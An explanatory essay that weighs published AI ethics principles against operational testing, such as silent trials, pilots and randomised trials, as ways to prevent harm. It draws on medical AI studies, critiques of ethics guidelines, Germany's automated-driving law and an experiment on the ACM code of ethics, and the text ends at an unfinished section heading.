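# AI ethics principles and operational testing: which of them prevents harm?

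## What ethics principles and operational tests are

An AI ethics principle is a general statement of what an AI system should respect or avoid, such as "be fair". It does not specify a test for whether a system meets it. Operational testing means judging a system by how it performs in the setting and with the people it is intended for. Both are meant to prevent harms, such as an AI system rejecting a qualified job applicant or missing a disease on a scan. Governments and companies began to publish principles in large numbers after 2016. Operational testing is older, and the term comes from weapons purchasing.

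### Principles

One widely used set of principles comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy. Its council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May of that year as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A typical line in the 2024 revision is that AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The passage goes on to rule out "unreasonable" risks but doesn't specify how large a risk that is or who would measure it.

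*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for public-sector teams from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is similarly general. A project should be "fair and non-discriminatory", and its team should "mitigate biases which may influence your model's outcome". The team still has to work out which biases count and how much of each it can tolerate. The guide also recommends a governance process around the values, so the list was evidently not meant to be enough on its own. Some principles are more specific. The OECD wants people harmed by a system to receive information that lets them challenge its output, and an outsider could at least check whether that information exists.

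In the standard count of these documents, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom had produced 34, while no African or South American country had produced one of its own. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

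The documents used the same words but disagreed a good deal about what they meant, which is the central worry of *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). Jobin and colleagues found that "transparency" could mean disclosing source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or even investments in AI, depending on the document. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

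Other reviewers have found much the same themes. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates several such reviews, including one by Floridi and colleagues (2018), which reduced six documents to five principles, and one by Fjeld and colleagues (2020), which found eight themes in 36 documents. The reviewers probably read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (July 2026) described the same convergence, along with a widely acknowledged gap between principles and practice.

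### Operational testing

govinfo's *Title 10*, the official text of the US laws on the armed forces, defines operational testing of military equipment as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", that determines whether an item is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Typical users matter because a radar that works for the engineers who built it may not work for a tired private in the rain.

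An operational test assesses "when and where the system will work", according to a glossary from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. The glossary's definition of suitability includes safety, human factors, maintenance and training. A machine can therefore do everything its designers promised and still fail because the people who need it cannot learn to use it or keep it running.

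The military version also has rules about who does the testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may advise on developmental tests, which accompany a system's design, but may hold no other responsibility for them. For major programmes, the provisions in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* bar the contractor's employees from conducting the operational test, with a limited exception. People who applied the idea to AI have emphasised realism more than independence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, traced 34 registered trials of devices on the American market and found that industry had sponsored 32 of them. Sponsors do not necessarily run the trials, but this arrangement is still much less independent than the Pentagon's rule requires.

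### The ladder from laboratory to randomised trial

Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for testing AI in steps. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, matched kinds of study with the claims that each can support. Stretched to cover other fields, and with pilots, staged rollouts and randomised trials added, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
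|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Developers score the system on past cases | Whether it works on data like those it learned from | Whether it will work elsewhere, or in other people's hands |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases; researchers record its output, which affects nobody | Performance on current cases and equipment | How people respond to the output |
| Pilot | Real use, limited in time, place, users or tasks, while someone monitors the results | How people use it, and the commoner failures | Rare harms; whether things improved, if there is nothing to compare with |
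| Staged rollout | Use expands in steps, each of which should depend on evidence from the one before | Problems that come with scale and new sites | Whether the system caused a change that merely coincided with it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which people or sites get the system | Whether the system changed the outcome measured | Effects in other places, after an update, or too rare for the size of the trial |

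A model's performance can differ greatly between the laboratory and a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at a Toronto children's hospital for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The team scored it by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on the fifth of the original data held back for testing.

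Between August and December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients. The doctors could not see its predictions and treated everyone as usual. The model's score fell to 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger, and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, so the team first adjusted for age and side, which brought the score to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and read them back in, the score rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 further kidneys, though it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed ones. No infant's treatment had depended on the faulty version, and it is hard to imagine a principle, or a test on the old data,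 that would have caught the format mismatch.

Even so, a silent trial doesn't test whether doctors act on the predictions or ignore them. Many silent trials also omit checks they could include. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical metrics such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patient. There are no formal guidelines for running such trials in health care.

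Pilots test a system with users. Some take place in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises the trial and often relaxes some rules while it lasts. A staged rollout can then loosen the supervision as evidence builds up. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* outlines one for a hypothetical chatbot, Consent-GPT, that talks patients through consent to an operation. At first the hospital evaluates every conversation and the surgeon reviews each patient's consent. Later they might review only the conversations that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient has flagged as difficult. The plan also includes a comparison with ordinary consent procedures. The definition of a staged rollout should make expansion depend on evidence, because a company can also expand on a fixed schedule and use the same term.

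The stages of testing do not have to come in a fixed order, and two of them can be combined. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, describes the stepped-wedge trial, in which sites get the system in turn until all of them have it. If the order is random, the sites still waiting serve as the comparison group, and the rollout is also a randomised trial. Randomised trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* recommends running silent trials first to learn how a model behaves under natural conditions, ideally by measuring something that correlates with the result doctors care about.

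### Safeguards, comparators and outcomes

A safeguard is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been. The definition rests on a comparison with something that did not happen:

harm prevented = harm without the safeguard − harm with it

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people who would do the job well. It buys a tool that ranks applicants, and its recruiters read only the top 300. Without any precaution, the tool ranks 50 of the 200 good applicants below the top 300, but with a precaution in place it ranks only 30 there. The precaution prevents 20 wrongful rejections, and it counts as a safeguard whether it began as a principle or as a test. If the employer would have bought a tool that missed only 30 anyway, the precaution prevented nothing.

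Whether the tool is any good is a separate question that depends on the comparator, meaning what the system is measured against. Suppose the recruiters would have overlooked 40 good applicants if they had read every application themselves. The tool would then do more harm than unaided recruiters if used without the precaution, but less if used with it. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* recommends comparing people who have the tool with people who lack it, since many such tools are meant to help someone decide. Comparing the tool directly with the recruiters would miss the effects of recruiters starting to trust its ranking. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* notes that the comparators in early medical studies often reflected real-world standards poorly.

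The other choice is what to count. An outcome is the harm or benefit itself, here a good applicant turned away. A proxy is something easier to measure that people assume tracks the outcome, such as how often the tool agrees with the recruiters' past choices. Proxies are far more common in practice. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as their main measure, three measured processes such as workflow, and only three measured what happened to patients. The researchers found registered trials through links in the regulator's summaries, so they will have missed some. Three is better read as a minimum, but even several times that number would be very few for a market of 1,357 authorised devices.

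### Two chains

A principle prevents harm only through a series of steps:

principle → decision → system → outcome

Suppose the employer adopts the principle "be fair". The principle can prevent harm only if someone there decides something differently because of it, and that may not happen. It may be on a website, unread by anyone who buys software, or the buyers may have read it but disagree about what it requires. "Fair" could mean that equal shares of men and women reach the top 300, or that equally good applicants have equal chances whatever their sex, and these two meanings can require different rankings. Mittelstadt points out that developers have to settle such contested concepts as they see fit.

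Suppose they do settle it and decide that an applicant's sex should play no part. The developer deletes that column from the data, but the tool may still mark women down, because career breaks and the names of sports clubs carry much of the same information. The decision would then have hardly changed the system. Even if the ranking does improve, the recruiters may still pass over the same people at interview, leaving the outcome unchanged.

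Testing has its own chain:

test → result → decision → outcome

The employer runs a silent trial for two months. The tool ranks every applicant, the recruiters work as before without seeing the ranking, and an analyst compares the ranking with their choices. If the analyst scored the tool by its agreement with the recruiters, a tool that had copied their prejudices would score perfectly. So the analyst has a panel assess a sample of applicants independently, and finds that the tool ranks good applicants with career breaks far too low.

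A test result prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If the employer has already signed the contract and announced a launch date, and never agreed in advance what result would stop the launch, the finding may only be noted in a slide deck. Whatever replaces the tool must also do less harm, which is easier to overlook. If the employer drops the tool and the recruiters go back to reading every application themselves, but overlook as many people with career breaks as the tool did, those applicants are no better off, even though the test worked and the employer acted on it.

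The employer can use both chains. The analyst checked career breaks because someone thought penalising them was unfair, so a principle prompted the test. A test can also make a vague principle more specific. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes combining the two formally through "gates" at each stage of development, which a system passes only if it meets measurable thresholds, including some for fairness. Catapang specifies in advance how to judge whether the gates work, but does not yet claim that they work better than other approaches.

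So it is useful to ask what principles add when tests are already in place, and the reverse. Signing up to "be fair" may add nothing for an employer that routinely breaks down its trial results by sex and career history, but it may help a great deal if it leads an employer to do that analysis when it would never have thought to otherwise.

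## The argument that principles do not change outcomes, and the replies

Critics of AI ethics argue that most principles do little more than improve the reputation of the organizations that adopt them, because developers have few reasons to follow the principles, cannot tell what they require and face no penalty for ignoring them. An employer, for example, can pledge to "be fair" and look better for it without spending any money.

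Mittelstadt makes the most careful version of the argument by comparing AI development with medicine. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, analysed 21 major guidelines and asked whether they had any real impact on decisions in the field. His answer was "No, most often not". Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless, and thinks they are dangerous as well as useless.

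Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) answers Munn point by point. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) also defends principles, but only as a starting point, and accepts much of the criticism.

### Why developers might not follow them

Mittelstadt chose medicine because the principles proposed for AI closely resemble the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. He argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

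- common aims and fiduciary duties
- a professional history with settled norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Doctors have one towards their patients, but companies and their employees owe theirs mainly to shareholders. The people the software affects may not be customers. In the hiring example, the employer pays for the tool, but the results affect the applicants. If treating applicants fairly costs money, nobody at the developer has a duty to act in their interest.

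Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that hospitals have budgets and drug companies want profits. He answers that strict regulation protects patients from the worst effects of those pressures. He also accepts that public bodies may have an implicit commitment to the public, so the contrast with medicine should be weaker when a welfare office, for example, builds its own system.

Medicine has also had longer to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has since expanded it into detailed opinions on particular practices. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses led to new American rules in the 1970s. Software engineers have short, fairly theoretical codes, and most countries let them practise without a licence. They also get less feedback than doctors, who often see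 a treatment go wrong. A developer may never hear about an applicant rejected by a ranking tool.

Munn makes the same point more harshly when he calls principles "isolated". He thinks the technology industry and the degree courses that train its workers largely ignore ethics, so a code for one product comes too late to change much. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where every participant agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

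*Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports more mixed results from a survey of 54 people working on AI. Of these, 91% thought it very important to design products ethically, but fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen or that they had time to think the issues through. Some struggled to justify the cost when there was no clear return. The researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject, so conditions elsewhere may well be worse.

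The survey also asked which principles respondents' companies claimed to follow. Privacy and security were the most common answers, at 41%, and autonomy and solidarity the least common, at 7%. Morley and colleagues point out that companies have to pay for data protection. The most common principles were therefore ones already backed by law, which fits Mittelstadt's view of what makes principles work in medicine.

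Lundgren replies, in part, that AI guidelines are still young. Most were about five years old when he wrote, and he describes them as being in their "methodological adolescence". That seems fair, since medicine did not have its present rules in 1847 either. But medicine made some of its largest improvements after terrible abuses, so its history is a weak argument for waiting.

He also notes that some guidelines already address company culture. The set he cites most often, which he helped to write, tells organisations to encourage ethical behaviour and show little tolerance for unethical behaviour. He admits that this is not a complete solution. Employers with a bad culture are presumably the least likely to adopt such a guideline, or to notice that they have failed to meet it.

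### Whether anyone can tell what they require

A developer who wants to follow the principles still has to work out what to do. Whittlestone and colleagues identify three difficulties. First, many principles are so general that people with opposed politics can accept them. People agree on "the benefit of humanity", for example, because it commits them to very little. Second, principles conflict with each other, and third, people can interpret the same word differently.

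Their example of a conflict involves a British House of Lords committee's view that no AI system should make a substantial difference to someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some systems can diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain their diagnoses. A hospital that followed the committee's view would have to reject a tool that might save lives.

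More specific principles avoid some of this trouble. Whittlestone and colleagues point to industry promises not to develop autonomous weapons, which outsiders can use to hold a company to account. But specific promises apply to fewer cases and attract more disagreement. Companies can also withdraw them easily, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Munn argues that vague principles are not only unhelpful but also convenient for companies, which can define "justice" or "sustainability" to suit a product they have already decided to build. He notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable.

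Lundgren replies that some vagueness is unavoidable, because "fairness" covers standards that nobody can meet all at once. Suppose that half of the employer's 1,000 applicants are recent graduates, of whom 150 would do the job well, and half are career changers, of whom 50 would. The tool shortlists 80% of the good applicants and 10% of the others in each group:

| Group | Good applicants shortlisted | Others shortlisted | Share of the group's shortlist who are good |
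|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 120 of 150 | 35 of 350 | 77% |
| Career changers | 40 of 50 | 45 of 450 | 47% |

Equally good graduates and career changers have the same chance of being shortlisted, but a recruiter who trusts the shortlist will be wrong about more than half of the career changers on it. The employer could set a higher threshold for career changers, so that 77% of those shortlisted were good, but the tool would then reject a larger share of good career changers than of good graduates. Some such conflict is inevitable when the groups differ and the tool makes mistakes. If a guideline set one standard for all uses, that standard would be wrong for some of them.

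Lundgren wants guidelines to make developers choose a standard, act on it and tell people what they chose. The set he helped write has more than 70 requirements, including one on balancing explainability against performance. It suggests that accuracy may matter more in health care and explanations more in policing. He argues that a requirement needn't specify how to build the system, as long as a non-ethicist can judge whether the developer has met it.

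Some of his examples meet that standard better than others. An auditor could check whether a company has written down who is responsible for data security, but would find it much harder to check whether its culture "strongly promotes ethical behavior". Publishing the choice of fairness standard lets customers shop elsewhere, but a job applicant usually has no say in which tool the employer buys.

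In 2026 Raphael Max proposed a stricter condition, arguing that a principle is useful only if it specifies what would count as satisfying or failing it. He also wants its advocates to confront the trade-offs and state their assumptions about feasibility, incentives, measurement and how people will respond. For the employer, "be fair" might become "in a silent trial, the tool must shortlist good applicants with and without career breaks at rates within five percentage points of each other, or we will not use it". Unlike "be fair", this version is specific enough to dispute. Someone could object that five points is too generous, or that career breaks are the wrong thing to look at.

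Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, propose a way to derive test cases from principles. They begin with 17 principles that an earlier review collected from guidelines around the world. For each one, testers draw up a set of criteria. For "do no harm", these could be the categories in an existing list of harmful content, such as publishing someone's private details. The testers then alter an innocent request so that it invites content of that kind, send it to a system that generates text, code or images, and record whether the system produces the content or refuses.

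The criteria have the advantage of showing which kinds of harm nobody has tested for yet. Tan and colleagues complain that researchers have concentrated on discrimination and neglected much else. They also acknowledge the basic obstacle that there is no settled way to judge whether an open-ended answer is acceptable.

This is still a laboratory test, and a refusal is only a proxy for preventing harm. The user might find the same material elsewhere, or might have had a good reason for asking, like a historian cataloguing atrocities. A developer could use the method to check whether a system breaks a stated rule, but would need operational testing to find out whether enforcing the rule helps anyone.

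Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that anyone can convert concepts such as fairness into numerical tests, or that any finite amount of testing could reveal every way a system might fail. Both doubts are reasonable if the aim is to certify a system as ethical, but they matter less when testing is meant to catch particular faults. The employer's five-point rule, for example, could stop a tool that was clearly unfair to people with career breaks, even though it could not establish that the tool was fair.

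### Whether anything happens to those who ignore them

The last difference Mittelstadt describes is in accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can end the doctor's career. A professional association for computing can expel a member, but that person can usually keep the same job. One question Mittelstadt would ask about any statement of principles is "What happens if I fail to follow it?" Most of the documents in this field attach very little consequence to failing to follow them.

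Hagendorff considers this the central weakness. A company that breaks its principles may lose some of its reputation, but he thinks the money at stake outweighs that risk. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane.

His evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. He mostly compares the guidelines' recommendations with reports of industry practice, and a gap between the two cannot show whether practice would have been worse without the guidelines. He also cites an experiment in which developers who had read a code of ethics answered hypothetical questions no differently from those who had not. Yet he describes great technical progress on privacy, fairness and explainability, which are popular themes in the guidelines. The guidelines may have encouraged that work, or they may have listed problems that engineers already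 knew how to tackle.

Mittelstadt cites better evidence, although it isn't about AI. It comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, on what influences unethical behaviour at work. Simply having a code made no detectable difference, but codes had an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Organisations that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not explain the whole effect. The finding is still evidence against the views that publishing a code is enough and that codes can never work.

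Lundgren agrees that guidelines on their own are toothless but doesn't think this counts against them, since governments or markets can supply the enforcement. His example is the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify, often without outside checks, that their products meet European standards. This example helps the critics more than he intends, because the mark is backed by law and doesn't rely on manufacturers' good intentions. European law requires it on the products it covers, and authorities can take products that do not comply off the market.

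He also suggests that companies could make legally binding announcements that they have followed a particular guideline, and so become liable if they have not. Liability would discourage companies from breaking their promises, but it would also give them a reason to promise less.

### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for publicising principles to look responsible, or to avoid regulation, while carrying on as before. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the equivalent for environmental claims. AI Myths, a website on misconceptions about AI, traces it to a backlash against guidelines in 2019.

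One prominent accusation of "ethical white-washing" came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He made it in an article published when the guidelines came out in April 2019. In a passage quoted by Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on some rejected text, Metzinger wrote that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". His account is worth more than an outsider's suspicion because he saw the process first-hand, but he had also lost some of the arguments within the group.

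Ethics washing might calm the public, who see that a company has principles and stop asking about its products, and it might also reassure legislators. Hagendorff argues that when companies adopt their own commitments, they suggest to lawmakers that the industry can govern itself and that specific laws are unnecessary. Munn agrees, and adds that work on principles takes money and expertise away from more effective activities.

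Lundgren answers that many guidelines guard against ethics washing by calling for transparency, audits and accountability. But a company that wants to look good without changing anything can also include transparency in its guidelines. A commitment to transparency guards against ethics washing only if outsiders can use it to get the facts.

Lundgren is more persuasive about Munn's alternatives. Munn recommends thinking more broadly about justice and power, and more narrowly about accuracy, documentation and audits. Lundgren points out that many guidelines already include these things. One of the audit schemes Munn praises has developers check their work against their organisation's own principles. If those principles are meaningless, it is hard to see what the audit would measure.

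### From principle to law: automated driving in Germany

Another reply to the objection that principles lack enforcement is that they can lead to enforceable rules later. Whittlestone and colleagues describe principles as a basis for professional commitments, international standards and regulation. Lundgren gives the example of the IEEE, an engineers' association, whose discussion document on ethical design was the starting point for several technical standards. A hospital or government department could then write such a standard into its contracts, so that a supplier who ignored it would lose the sale.

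Germany is an unusually clear case of principles coming before a law. In September 2016 its transport ministry set up an ethics commission on automated driving, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission published 20 guidelines on 20 June 2017. According to Traffic Technology Today, the cabinet then adopted a plan to carry them out. The Act on Autonomous Driving came into force on 28 July 2021. According to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), the act allows driverless vehicles in defined areas if a human "technical supervisor" can intervene in an emergency.

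Two of the commission's rules closely resemble provisions in the act. As *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) summarises them, protecting human life must always come first in a dangerous situation, and in an unavoidable accident the system must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The act added section 1e to Germany's Road Traffic Act. That section requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority if some harm is unavoidable. If the system can only choose which people to endanger, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

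The commission held that automated driving was ethically required if it caused fewer accidents than human drivers, a condition it called a "positive balance of risk". This was the guideline closest to an operational test, but Section 1e sets technical requirements without a maximum accident rate.

The act also leaves some of the hardest questions open, such as whether a car may swerve towards one person to avoid three. Kirchmair (2023) refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

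The published guidelines cannot have caused a third apparent success, the German legal requirement that cars with automated functions record when control changes hands. The commission did want vehicles to record whether the human or the computer was driving, as iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, notes in its summary. But the requirement belongs to an earlier amendment, which Parliament had already passed when the commission reported on 20 June 2017 and which took effect the next day.

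Even the two rules that did carry over might have become law anyway. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because doing so would violate the passengers' dignity. Lawyers drafting rules for driverless cars would have known that judgment even without a commission. Still, Kirchmair says the commission's report paved the way for the act, and the two overlap closely enough that the report probably influenced at least the wording.

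The case may not tell us much about principles in general. Christoph Luetge, who sat on the commission, wrote in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that few if any codes this broad had come before regulation of automated driving. The ministry responsible for road traffic had also asked for the guidelines, and its government could turn them into law, a route that a company's list of values doesn't have.

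The German guidelines led to a law that requires manufacturers to design their vehicles in a certain way, but the law's existence does not show that it has prevented injuries. Crashes in which a car can avoid one person only by hitting another are presumably very rare, so it could take many years of driving to find out whether the law has changed who gets hurt.

### No effect, no effect alone, or a harmful one

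Critics often conflate three claims: that principles have no effect, that they have no effect alone, and that they do harm by delaying regulation. The first claim implies the second. But someone could believe that principles need enforcement without believing that they delay regulation, or the reverse.

The strongest claim is that principles have no effect, and Munn comes close to it when he calls them useless. To support it, researchers would have to compare similar organisations with and without principles, measure the harm their systems cause, and include enough organisations to detect a modest difference. Interviews and hypothetical questions cannot settle the matter, because they don't measure harm. A survey of developers would not be enough either, since principles might affect outcomes by influencing lawmakers or buyers instead. The German case counts against the claim, unless parliament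 would have written the same rules without the commission.

Mittelstadt defends the claim that principles have no effect alone, as his title suggests. Testing it properly would take four groups of organisations: some with principles, some with enforced audits, some with both and some with neither. Suppose the average number of good applicants wrongly rejected came out like this:

| | No enforced audit | Enforced audit |
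|---|---|---|
| **No principle** | 50 | 35 |
| **Principle** | 50 | 30 |

In these invented figures, the principle prevents no wrongful rejections by itself but prevents five when there is also an audit, perhaps because it prompts the auditor to look at career breaks. If the figure with both the principle and the audit had been 35, the principle would have been unnecessary. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites suggests that codes do little without enforcement. It does not show how well enforcement works without a code, which an organisation also needs to know when deciding whether to write one.

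The claim that principles do damage by delaying regulation requires a different kind of evidence. Munn can consistently hold that principles have no influence on developers and a great deal on legislators, but he has to support each claim separately. He quotes scholars who believe that companies promote ethics to delay laws, which is evidence of motive but doesn't show that the companies succeeded. Better evidence would be a bill that legislators dropped or weakened after accepting a company's principles as a substitute, or a comparison of how quickly similar governments acted with and without such promises from companies. Researchers would then have to show that earlier or stronger regulation would have prevented some harm.

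Europe's experience does not obviously fit the claim. The Commission proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021, two years after publishing the guidelines that Metzinger denounced, and the proposal drew partly on them. The Commission might have moved faster without the guidelines, but it might also have been less sure what to put in the bill.

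## An experiment on software developers and a code of ethics

The experiment that Hagendorff cites against guidelines tested a code of ethics for software developers in general. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical dilemmas. People who had seen the code did not answer any of them significantly differently from people who had not.

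The code belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that adopted its first code in 1972. The code's general principles are much like those for AI. According to a summary of the code, computing professionals should "avoid harm", "be honest and trustworthy" and "be fair and take action not to discriminate". The ACM says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and the researchers wanted to know whether it does.

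### What the participants did

The researchers took most of their vignettes from 82 posts about ethics on a question-and-answer site for programmers, and adapted the rest from a 1998 study of business students. They tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and mostly kept those the students disagreed about, because people don't need a code of ethics when the choice is obvious.

Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer and was randomly assigned one of two descriptions of it. One group, of 29 students and 49 professionals, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The other group, of 34 students and 56 professionals, read that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Participants then chose between two actions in each vignette or said they were unsure.

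One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars contained software that detected an official inspection and cut pollution only while it lasted. Participants had to say whether they would write software to evade a test:

| | Would build it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students, ACM code** | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| **Students, no code** | 7 | 3 | 24 |
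| **Professionals, ACM code** | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| **Professionals, no code** | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code would build the software, compared with 38% of those who had not. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. It is more worrying that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to build it, even though 100 of the 105 said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

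Participants may not have read the code of ethics. The researchers could check this for the students, whose activity on the page they recorded. When they excluded the two students who had neither opened the full text nor spent 30 seconds on the company description, they still found no effect. They did not track the professionals, for privacy reasons.

### The comparison with "strong ethical standards"

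The control group had also read an appeal to ethics. "Strong ethical standards" is vaguer than the ACM code but still a principle, so the experiment compared a detailed set of principles with a one-line version. We would expect the same result if neither had any effect or if both had the same effect. A third group that read nothing about ethics could have helped to distinguish these possibilities, although 11 dilemmas in a row would probably have made anyone suspect that the study was about ethics.

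This is the right comparison for a company that already talks about ethics and is wondering whether to adopt a longer code, but not for deciding whether principles are useless.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends mainly on the number of participants, and here the numbers were small. Suppose that about half of the professionals would choose each action in some vignette. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two groups would vary by chance, is then:

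√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)] ≈ 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points

Researchers usually call a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if the code did nothing. To have an 80% chance of finding such a gap, they need a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger still:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 9.8 ≈ 27 percentage points

So the code would have had to change the answers of more than a quarter of the professionals for the study to detect its effect reliably. The study had about a 50% chance of detecting a 19-point effect and less than a 20% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, even though a 10-point effect would mean 100 fewer developers in every thousand willing to write cheating software. The study included even fewer students, so an effect on them had to be about 35 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

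These figures are for a single vignette. Eleven tests would produce at least one false positive about 43% of the time if they were independent, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. If the code affected only one vignette, the correction would raise the threshold for the professionals from 27 points to about 36.

The largest gap among the professionals, 21 percentage points, was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 35 of the 49 who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 who had not. The researchers' test gives a p-value of about .02 for that vignette alone, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the code had no effect. That isn't low enough to be convincing, because this was the largest gap among 11 vignettes. The two groups of students also answered that vignette almost identically, so the gap was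 probably luck, but only a larger study could tell.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results. In a university press release (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill said only that they "were unable to find any effect". That is a fair description, because the study is decent evidence against a very large effect of the ACM code on these answers but weak evidence against a modest one.

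Answers to vignettes are also only a proxy for conduct. Software engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers about the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. Participants in the experiment didn't risk defying a manager or losing a job, so a code might have even less effect at work than it did here. It might also have more, because an employee can cite a code when refusing an order, and the experiment involved no orders.

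### Whether stories work better than codes

After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had said they would build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might behave better if they saw how their decisions resembled notorious ones.

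That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomise who recognised the story. Students who follow news about corporate wrongdoing may already have been more scrupulous. Someone who had just agreed to write cheating software might also have avoided mentioning Volkswagen. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, though most American developers had presumably heard of it by 2018, so the question probably did not measure who knew about it. Even if knowing the story did help, it may have helped only with a vignette that closely resembled it.

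Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, ran a better test of a similar idea, assigning stories to participants at random. They asked 29 practitioners, most of them not especially interested in responsible AI, to list the harms that their own projects might cause. Everyone did one task without stories. For a second task, some read ordinary AI-written stories about possible harms, while others read stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one such story, maintenance software kept postponing repairs to a lift because few people used it, until the lift trapped a disabled employee who depended on it.

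People who read the ordinary stories spent 8.3 minutes on the second task, up from 7.5 on the first. Those who read the vivid ones went from 5.4 minutes to 16.6, and added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. However, listing more harms is only a proxy for preventing them, and the vivid-story group may have spent some of the extra time reading the more elaborate stories. Two months later, several people from that group reported changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data, but only nine of the 25 people contacted replied. Vivid stories seem to get developers to look for harms, but it is much less certain that developers then build safer systems.

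### Experiments on business codes

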